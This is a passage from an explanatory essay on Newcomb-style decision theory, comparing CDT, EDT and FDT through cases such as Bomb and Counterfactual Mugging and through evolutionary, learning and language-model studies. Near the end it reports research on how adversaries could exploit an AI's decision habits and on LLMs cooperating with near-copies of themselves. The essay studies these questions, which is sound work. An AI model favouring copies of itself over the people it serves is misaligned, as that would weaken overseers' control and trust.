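| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers do at least as well as one-boxers among agents who see a full box and among those who see an empty one. One-boxers still do far better overall, because 99% of them see a full box and only 1% of two-boxers do. Schwarz similarly argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that someone who already sees the million does better by following CDT, and that FDT does better only if we also count its effect on who gets to see the million.

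In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells discusses whether to count that effect. In his Bluecomb case, an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue gets much richer, but nobody would infer that he chose well, since he leaves $1,000 behind each time. Wells says that Newcomb's predictor is no different. If it fills the box for people whose brains have a certain property, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack, then one-boxers are richer because they had better opportunities.

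Blue's eye colour has nothing to do with how he decides, which weakens the comparison. If the predictor's scan detects the reasoning that leads someone to one-box, the property it detects is part of how she chooses as well as the source of her opportunity. Wells counts that property among the agent's circumstances because the agent cannot causally affect it when she chooses. A causal decision theorist would separate choice from circumstances in this way, but Yudkowsky and Soares would not.

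In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor bases its predictions on nationality. This predictor doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so FDT seems to recommend two-boxing, although the one-boxers are still richer. MacAskill thinks this undermines the motivation for FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. But if the agent knows the method and knows that she is Scottish, her case is much like Bluecomb. Her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT recommends two-boxing as well. The example is more awkward for FDT if she doesn't know how the predictor works. She may then have good evidence that one-boxers get rich but no idea whether her decision function has anything to do with it.

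Wells also offers a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and EDT still does badly. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it, which is plainly a waste. A predictor also controls a light. It turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and it expects her to take the box for nothing, and off if the box holds the bill and it expects her to pay. Otherwise, the predictor tosses another coin to set the light. She may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

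If she looks, and the predictor is perfect, EDT evaluates her options as follows:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for nothing | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on, for example, paying is evidence that the predictor expected payment, and in that case the light would have been off if the box held a bill. So the box must hold the cheque, and she gains $6,000 − $3,000. Paying looks better whatever the light shows. An evidential decision theorist foresees that she will pay if she looks and lose $2,000 on average, so she gives up $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for nothing, and averages a loss of $1,000. A causal decision theorist looks, ignores the light, and averages a gain of $1,000.

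A coin toss determined what was in the box, so the predictor's favouritism can't explain this result. That makes the argument from wealth stronger here than in Newcomb's problem, but it works only against EDT. An FDT agent also takes the box without paying, because no policy of paying could have changed how the coin landed.

### Varying the act or varying the theory

Greene tries to explain why the argument from wealth persuades some people and not others. He compares decision theory to a drug trial, in which researchers vary the treatment and observe the effect on the disease. A decision theorist can run a similar trial as a thought experiment, but must first choose what to vary. If the theorist varies the act and holds fixed everything the act cannot affect, including the contents of the boxes, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. The theorist could instead vary the decision theory that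 people follow, starting from the time when they could have adopted it. People whose theory recommends one-boxing will then usually find the million, because their theory influences the prediction.

Both trials measure ordinary causal effects. Greene therefore thinks that someone can favour one-boxing, even when the million is visible, and still agree with causal decision theorists that causes are what matter.

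He prefers the second trial. Illness, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want, and he finds it odd to add rationality to the list. If two people have the same aims, abilities, beliefs and luck, the more rational one should tend to do better. A causal decision theorist need not find this odd, because any trait becomes a hindrance when somebody powerful enough rewards people for lacking it. Here the trait is a willingness to take $1,000.

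Greene's test does not support one-boxing when the prediction was made before the agent was born, because no theory she adopts could have influenced it. He says that a trial of such a case would really test whatever process produced her. In Counterfactual Mugging, payers do better than refusers if the trial begins before the toss, but worse if it begins after the coin lands tails. The trial is therefore a useful way to restate the dispute about Omega, but someone who doubts that it should begin before the toss will learn nothing from the result.

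MacAskill would assess acts and dispositions separately. A theory can correctly state which acts are rational and still be a poor guide to live by. Similarly, in chess, checkmate decides who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows sensible rules about openings and the safety of the queen. MacAskill recommends using CDT to assess everything, including acts, rules and characters. It may then be best to be a person who one-boxes, although each act of one-boxing is a mistake. This is close to what Parfit said about the hitchhiker. MacAskill objects only to the phrase "rational irrationality", because the rational disposition and the irrational act are different things.

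Yudkowsky and Soares ask anyone who holds this view which decision theory they would want a beloved daughter to follow, and whether they would hide the textbooks on the correct one from her. MacAskill answers that it depends on what the parent knows. A parent who had looked into her opaque box and seen the million would hope that she took both boxes. With transparent boxes, the daughter can see the million herself, and a parent standing beside her would still hope that she took both. But a parent choosing her upbringing years earlier would hope that she one-boxes. The question does show that it is uncomfortable to believe a theory and hope that your children don't, but the answer depends on when a choice should be judged, which was already in dispute.

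### Newcomb's Revenge and the fairness test

Any decision theory can look bad in a hostile enough world. As Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, someone might set out to punish people for following FDT, and an engineer in that world would be wise to build an agent that follows a different theory. Greene excludes such cases, comparing them to a drug trial in which patients who took a flu drug did worse than those on a placebo, but only because someone had poisoned everyone who took the drug. In a fair test, rewards may depend on what people choose but not directly on the theory they used to choose it.

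In 2022 Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, described a case that satisfies this condition and still punishes one-boxers. In Newcomb's Revenge, a demon has worked out what the agent would do in Newcomb's original problem. If she would two-box there, the demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she would one-box there, it is empty. She may now take the opaque box or both boxes. Everyone should take both, because her choice in front of these boxes isn't what the demon predicted. With 99% accuracy in both problems, the expected winnings are:

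| What the agent does in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box | $11,000 | $991,000 |

Among agents who will face one of these problems, one-boxers do better only if Newcomb's problem is slightly more likely than the Revenge. Schwarz sees no reason to think either is more likely in general, so he denies that one-boxers do better overall. The case resembles that of No-mega, the predictor that rewards people for refusing Omega.

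Yudkowsky and Soares have a narrower condition. They claim that FDT does best in "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. This would exclude the Revenge, where the outcome depends on her behaviour in a different dilemma.

Counterfactual predictors may not pass this test themselves. Under Drescher's rule, the outcome for an agent who sees an empty box depends on what she would have done had she seen a full one. In Counterfactual Mugging, Omega rewards people on heads for what they would have done on tails. If outcomes in a fair problem may depend only on what agents actually do, then neither predictor is fair to these agents, and neither is the driver who leaves a traveller in the desert. The draft that Schwarz refereed allowed for this by letting outcomes depend on the agent's "actual and counterfactual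 behavior in the dilemma at hand". The counterfactual predictors then pass, provided that seeing a full box and seeing an empty one belong to the same dilemma.

But we could make the Revenge part of the same dilemma in the same way. Suppose that a demon tosses a fair coin, presents Newcomb's problem on heads and the Revenge on tails, and tells the agent how the coin landed. Her payoffs now depend only on what she does, or would do, within one game. One-boxing on heads is worth an average of $500,500, and two-boxing on heads is worth $501,000. According to FDT, an agent who understood the game should therefore two-box when she met Newcomb's boxes. If adding a coin toss can turn an unfair problem into a fair one, then whether a problem counts as fair depends on little more than how somebody divided up the story.

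The example suggests a better defence of FDT than calling the Revenge unfair. An FDT agent loses there only if she had no reason to expect it, and every policy loses in some situations that the agent thought unlikely. The defence then depends on how common each kind of predictor is. One of Schwarz's readers argued that people constantly trust those who seem trustworthy, whereas hardly anyone sets out to reward the treacherous. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, their reputations and one another, so everyday examples of trust may not support one-boxing by purely selfish agents. Schwarz seems right about most examples, but the reader is surely also right that vengeful demons are rarer than people who refuse to deal with cheats.

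Schwarz also objects that "depends on", as used in the fairness test, means different things to different theorists. EDT's defenders will read it as evidential dependence, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT. A causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's original problem unfair, because the outcome depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz suspects that FDT does best on every fair problem only if FDT's own notion of dependence decides which problems are fair.

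His case of Procreation shows how odd the results can be. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0. Suppose also that he would have had a 5% chance of existing if FDT had recommended childlessness. FDT then values childlessness at 0.05 × 100 = 5 and children at 10, so if he follows FDT too, he has children and is miserable. A follower of CDT in his place would reason that he already exists, so he would have no children and be happy.

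A defender of FDT who calls Procreation unfair because the outcome depends on the father's behaviour as well as the son's would have to say the same of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, where the outcome depends on the twin's behaviour too. Yudkowsky and Soares count that problem among FDT's successes.

### The bomb in the free box

MacAskill's best-known objection uses much higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100. Left is free but contains a live bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict which box she would take. It put the bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. It errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor wrote in a note that it had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so no one will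 ever hear what she did.

UDT's recommendation depends on what the simulated agent saw. One of MacAskill's readers pointed out that if she saw an empty Left box, anybody sensible would have taken it, so a real bomb would mean that the predictor had malfunctioned. In that case UDT recommends Right, as everyone else does. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) presents the version that causes trouble for UDT, in which both boxes are transparent and Omega predicts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

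Suppose that she considers dying as bad as losing $1,000,000, as in the usual figures for Parfit's Hitchhiker. Her expected losses are:

| | Judged before the prediction | Judged once she sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $0.000000000000000001 | $1,000,000 |
| Take Right | $100 | $100 |

FDT recommends the policy with the smaller loss in the first column, so she takes Left and burns. Even if she valued her life more highly, FDT would still recommend Left unless she would rather lose 10²⁶ dollars than die. MacAskill also didn't need such an accurate predictor. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends Left whenever the predictor errs less than once in 10,001 cases.

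Bomb has the same structure as the version of Transparent Newcomb in which the predictor simulates the agent seeing an empty box B and fills the real one only if she would leave the $1,000 behind. In both cases, the predictor checks whether she would accept the worst result after seeing bad news, and if she would, she almost never faces that news. Taking Left with the bomb in it corresponds to leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box, taking Right corresponds to taking the $1,000, and finding Left empty corresponds to finding the million.

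MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what each act will bring her, she should choose the act that brings her most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this. But leaving $1,000 beside a visible million, paying the driver in town, and paying Omega after tails all violate the principle too. Anyone who recommends one of these acts has already rejected it. Bomb therefore doesn't raise a new principle against them, though it does show how much an agent can lose by rejecting this one.

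### Replies on behalf of taking Left

Demski replies that MacAskill forgets the odds when he uses the word "bizarre". He thinks every decision problem should come with a procedure that reliably puts agents into it, and that we should judge a policy by how it does across everything the procedure could produce. Any procedure that produces Bomb will show a bomb to a Left-taker only about once in 10²⁴ attempts, so taking Left is the best policy given the probabilities stated in the problem.

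MacAskill had anticipated the appeal to prior probabilities and objected with an example about sandwiches. Someone's prior was that she prefers avocado to hummus, but she has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Choosing by her prior seems to mean eating avocado. Demski convincingly replies that the best policy according to her prior is to take whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. UDT therefore recommends hummus, just as it gave the usual answer about Dai's urn.

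Demski's main reply is less convincing. It amounts to comparing the agent with a gambler who accepted excellent odds and lost, since losing doesn't make a bet irrational. But the gambler has already lost his stake, while the agent facing the bomb can still save her life by paying $100. To show that she should give up her life, Demski needs the claim that the policy that was best in advance determines what is rational now, which MacAskill denies.

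The August 2025 essay *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* instead denies that the agent knows she will burn. The agent in the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb, so the agent can't tell whether she is the simulated one. If she is, taking Left harms nobody and saves the real agent $100. The essay compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. The box in front of her holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. The essay argues that it is pointless to ask whether she should take the box if the coin landed tails, because she can't tell which room she is in.

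This is Aaronson's argument again, but in Bomb it requires the agent to be much more confident that she is the simulation. A 1% chance was enough to justify paying in Counterfactual Mugging. Here, if death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she must be more than 99.99% sure before she should risk taking Left to save somebody $100.

How sure she should be depends on what she would do. If she would take Right, both the simulation and the real agent see a bomb, so the chance that she is the simulation is about one half. If she would take Left, the real agent almost never sees a bomb, and she is almost certainly the simulation. For a causal decision theorist, the argument therefore supports whichever choice she already expected to make. (It does move an evidential decision theorist, for whom choosing Left is itself evidence that she isn't real.)

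A reader of the 2025 essay pointed out that FDT still recommends Left if the predictor only analysed the agent's brain and never ran a simulation. The essay's argument may explain why some people should take Left in MacAskill's original story, but it cannot be why FDT recommends Left.

Another reader observed that in practice almost any doubt about the set-up favours Right. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the bomb is in Left whatever the agent would do, perhaps because the note is a fraud. A policy of taking Left then costs her $1,000 on average, compared with $100 for Right, so FDT recommends Right. No real person could be confident enough in a dead stranger's accuracy to take Left. Bomb is therefore much less alarming as a prediction of what FDT's followers would do, although MacAskill can still stipulate that the agent has no such doubts.

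Someone who wants to one-box at a visible million and also survive Bomb might follow the best policy except when it requires a sacrifice that would prove the prediction wrong. A Left-taker sees the bomb only if the predictor was wrong about her, whereas a one-boxer who sees the million was predicted correctly. An agent with this rule would pay the driver, leave the $1,000 beside the million and pay Omega after tails, but she would take Right in Bomb. Since the predictor would foresee this, she would nearly always find the bomb and pay $100.

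That is a small loss for never burning to death, but the same rule costs her a great deal in the matching version of the transparent boxes. The predictor would know that she would take the $1,000 even if the other box were empty, so she would get only $1,000, while an FDT agent would almost always get $1,001,000.

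## Agents that evolve, learn or are trained

Philosophers stipulate that the one-boxers and two-boxers compared so far follow their theories. Natural selection, experience or training might produce agents that leave the $1,000 when they can see the million, or that pay Omega, but might instead produce agents that refuse to do so.

### Breeding one-boxers

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates CDT and FDT agents competing for survival. The simulation of the transparent boxes starts with 3,000 agents, half CDT and half FDT. In every generation, each agent plays 100 rounds against a predictor that follows Drescher's rule and is 99% accurate. The prizes are 1,000 and 10,000 units of utility. After each generation, the program randomly selects 1% of the agents to copy and 1% to delete, with high earners more likely to be copied and low earners more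 likely to be deleted. To imitate mutation, it also gives 0.1% of the agents a type chosen at random.

On average, the two types earn the following in each round:

- FDT: 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910
- CDT: 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100

So while the types are equally common, FDT agents should account for about 27 of every 30 births and only 3 of every 30 deaths. They soon took over the population. Topper also tried starting with only CDT agents, and after 200 generations the population was the same as under the original starting conditions. Mutation produced the first few FDT agents, which did well immediately because their winnings did not depend on how many other FDT agents there were.

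Topper wanted the issue "settled empirically" instead of by philosophical argument, but he could learn little from the simulation. He programmed one type to one-box at a full box whenever that was the better policy and the other always to two-box, so anyone could have worked out their winnings before running it. The same is true of a further test in which he drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random. One-boxing is the better policy only if the accuracy exceeds a threshold that depends on the ratio of the stakes, as it did for the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker. Below the threshold, FDT agents take both boxes too, and the types earn the same. Topper reports that FDT quickly dominated in three of his first six runs. If the two prizes are independent draws from the same range, with the larger one going into box B, the accuracy exceeds the threshold about 61% of the time, so one would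 expect FDT to dominate in three or four runs out of six.

The simulation also tests behaviour rather than reasoning, so an agent who one-boxed out of superstition would have spread just as fast. Topper left out EDT, considering it unpopular and flawed, but EDT agents would have taken both full boxes and died out along with CDT's followers.

A causal decision theorist could have predicted all of this, since the simulation is a computer version of Greene's second drug trial, which varies the theory people follow. The result also depends on which predictors are in the environment. If Topper had filled it with the demon from Newcomb's Revenge, which rewards people who would two-box in Newcomb's original problem, two-boxers would have come to dominate the population.

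More interestingly, Topper's simulation leaves out agents that can fool the predictor, because its predictor is equally accurate about every agent. Suppose a mutation produced an agent that the predictor mistook for a one-boxer 99% of the time, but that took both boxes. It would earn 0.99 × 11,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10,900 a round, which is 990 more than an honest one-boxer, and its descendants would spread until predictors learned to recognise them. Topper mentions the hypothesis that human intelligence evolved partly through competition between liars and lie detectors, but his agents cannot get better at lying or at detecting lies, so we cannot learn from the simulation whether evolution would favour honest hitchhikers or the gifted liars that Parfit had in mind.

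Topper points out that his transparent-box simulation also represents Parfit's Hitchhiker. He did not simulate Counterfactual Mugging, but its outcome is easy to work out. If every agent met Omega many times, with a new coin toss each time, payers would average $4,950 a meeting and come to dominate the population. If a single toss decided the payoffs for a whole generation and the coin landed tails, refusers would leave more descendants. Selection can favour paying because results accumulate over many tosses, whereas Nesov's agent faces only one.

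### Learning about a box that is never full

Selection compares agents of different types, but an individual who learns from experience has to discover a better policy while following a worse one. In Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, an agent who would take both boxes when both are full always sees an empty box B. However many rounds she plays, she never observes what happens when someone sees the million and leaves the $1,000. If she became willing to leave it, the predictor would start filling the box, but she has no experience that would lead her to try this. The difficulty is worse in Parfit's Hitchhiker, because an agent who would refuse to pay dies in the desert and can't learn from the outcome.

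Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is meant for agents whose hypotheses do not describe the world completely. It can handle many problems with predictors if they satisfy a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, what happens to an agent must not depend on what she would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Transparent Newcomb violates this condition when the predictor is perfect. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing box B full has no chance of seeing it full, yet box B is empty because of what she would do in that situation.

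Even a very small error rate restores the condition. If the predictor is wrong once in a million rounds, the two-boxer can actually find a full box, so her response to it is no longer hypothetical. Counterfactual Mugging satisfies the condition even with a perfect Omega, because the coin lands tails half the time whatever the agent would do. By this test, Transparent Newcomb is harder than Counterfactual Mugging, although more people are willing to one-box than to pay.

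However, an agent won't necessarily learn to one-box just because she sometimes sees a full box. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent records what she saw, did and won. When she finds a full box, she usually takes both boxes, but she occasionally experiments by leaving the $1,000. In her record, two-boxing at a full box pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If she learns by comparing acts in the same situation, she will conclude that she should two-box, as CDT and EDT recommend.

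She would reach the opposite conclusion if she compared her average winnings under different policies. Suppose that she one-boxes at a full box with probability x. The predictor simulates her once, with its own random draw, and fills box B if the simulated agent one-boxes. The real box is then full with probability x, and her average winnings are

x × [$1,000,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000] + (1 − x) × $1,000 = $1,000,000x + $1,000(1 − x²).

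If she raises x from 5% to 6%, her average winnings rise from about $50,998 to $60,996. They keep rising with x until she always one-boxes. She can discover this without a theory of predictors, as long as she changes her policy for long enough to notice the difference and the predictor takes the change into account. If the predictor worked from an old copy of her, its predictions would not change, and one-boxing more often would only lose her money.

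The same contrast appears in Counterfactual Mugging. An agent who compares her results after tails learns that paying costs her $100 and refusing costs nothing. An agent who compares her results over long runs of tosses learns to pay. So experience does not settle whether an agent should update or be updateless, because each way of learning already evaluates choices as one side of the dispute recommends.

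Both kinds of learner need to meet some predictors. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, considers AI systems that rarely or never do. He calls a weakness an Achilles heel if designers could introduce it through design or training, it would persist, and it would cause failures in unusual situations but hardly any in ordinary ones. One of his examples is updating on what is visible in the boxes in Transparent Newcomb. A system with this habit could perform superbly in every test its developers ran and still lose to an adversary who had its source code and offered it a deal that exploited the habit.

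Casper judges decision theories only by whether an agent would want to commit to them in advance, a standard that causal decision theorists reject. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that a causal decision theorist who foresaw such problems would modify herself, so the weakness might not persist. It would be more likely to last in a system that could not change itself, or that first learned of predictors when it already faced one.

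### Language models and their near-copies

Large language models learn from text and from feedback on their answers, and nobody programs a decision theory into them. They may well interact with near-copies of themselves, since many AI agents run on the same few models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond to similarity with the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times.

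When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, the models behaved very differently from one another:

| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
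| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most, in 70% of samples, at a score of 80%, then fell to zero at higher scores |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

The models' written reasoning suggests that they did not cooperate out of kindness. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the justifications, and it rated self-interest as important for every model, while concern for the players' total winnings was mostly absent. As the scores rose, the models relied more on the argument that similar reasoners will choose alike, which appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, as CDT would, and defected even when told that the two were 100% similar.

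A similarity score does not by itself settle what a player should do. Take the payoffs that Topper used in his own simulation of the Prisoner's Dilemma: 7 each if both cooperate, 4 each if both defect, and 10 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 1. Let s be the score, read as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. If the other player does the opposite the rest of the time, the expected payoffs are:

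- Cooperating: 7s + (1 − s) = 1 + 6s
- Defecting: 4s + 10(1 − s) = 10 − 6s

Cooperation is then better when s is above 75%. But most of the models that calculated this way assumed that a player who did not copy them would defect. On that assumption, defecting always yields 4, and cooperation is better when s is above 50%. Two models that treat evidence and causation the same way could therefore disagree when s is 60% because they made different assumptions about what the other player would otherwise do.

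Some of the cooperation was also hard to justify on any theory. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. A follower of FDT should care a great deal about where the score comes from, because two agents can agree on many questions even if their choices in this game don't depend on the same function.

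The Prisoner's Dilemma also tests only part of the reasoning that would lead a model to pay Omega. It shows whether a model treats another party's behaviour as depending on its own choice, but not whether the model would choose without regard to something it had observed. An evidential decision theorist could always cooperate with a twin and still refuse to pay Omega after seeing the coin land tails.

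### Asking models about Newcomb's problem

In 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that comes closer to testing this. Some questions have agreed answers, such as what EDT recommends in a given case, and test how well a model understands the theories. Others test which theory's advice the model prefers. The researchers found that more capable models tended to favour EDT. The AI company Anthropic reported the same pattern when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

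*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong review of Anthropic's evaluation, doubts that the models are really moving towards EDT. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model scored almost full marks for understanding the theories, but fell far short of endorsing all of EDT's answers. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 said that it did not endorse EDT. The review suggests that as models understand the theories better, they move towards some other pattern of decisions, which a test designed to separate EDT from CDT cannot measure properly. It hints that this pattern is FDT.

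In the comments, members of the team behind the questions replied that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all of them. The trend therefore fits either theory. Emery Cooper, one of the team, also examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT:

| Kind of question | Number |
|---|---|
| EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all give the same answer | 13 |
| EDT gives a different answer from updateless EDT and FDT | 2 |
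| EDT and FDT differ because the question mentions EDT by name | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Of Opus 4.7's 17 disagreements with EDT, 13 were on questions where it also disagreed with FDT. If it had been following FDT, its disagreements with EDT should have been concentrated where the two theories differ. One of these questions resembled a problem in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer, much like Nozick's case of the scholar and the baseball player. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although the team reads both EDT and FDT as recommending smoking.

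Cooper left out another 16 questions that mix decision theory with other concerns. One is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as favouring CDT on the test. But a model could easily give that answer on the grounds that the programmer can choose her own methods. Including such questions probably made Opus 4.7 look less favourable to EDT than it was.

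The set does contain a few questions where updating matters, including versions of Parfit's Hitchhiker and Counterfactual Mugging. The two disagreements in the table's second row are of this kind, but two answers are far too few to show whether the model is updateless, especially without knowing how many similar questions it answered as EDT recommends. A stated preference is weak evidence of what a model would do with real money at stake. Models were presumably trained on some of the philosophical literature, and a model that recognises Counterfactual Mugging may be repeating an argument from that literature.

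The team tentatively plans to measure updatelessness separately, mostly by adding questions on which EDT and UDT disagree. One commenter had offered $256 to anyone who would add FDT's answers to the existing questions, but the team pointed out that this would add little while so few of them separate the theories. The next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.8, came out in May 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it has no section on decision theory.
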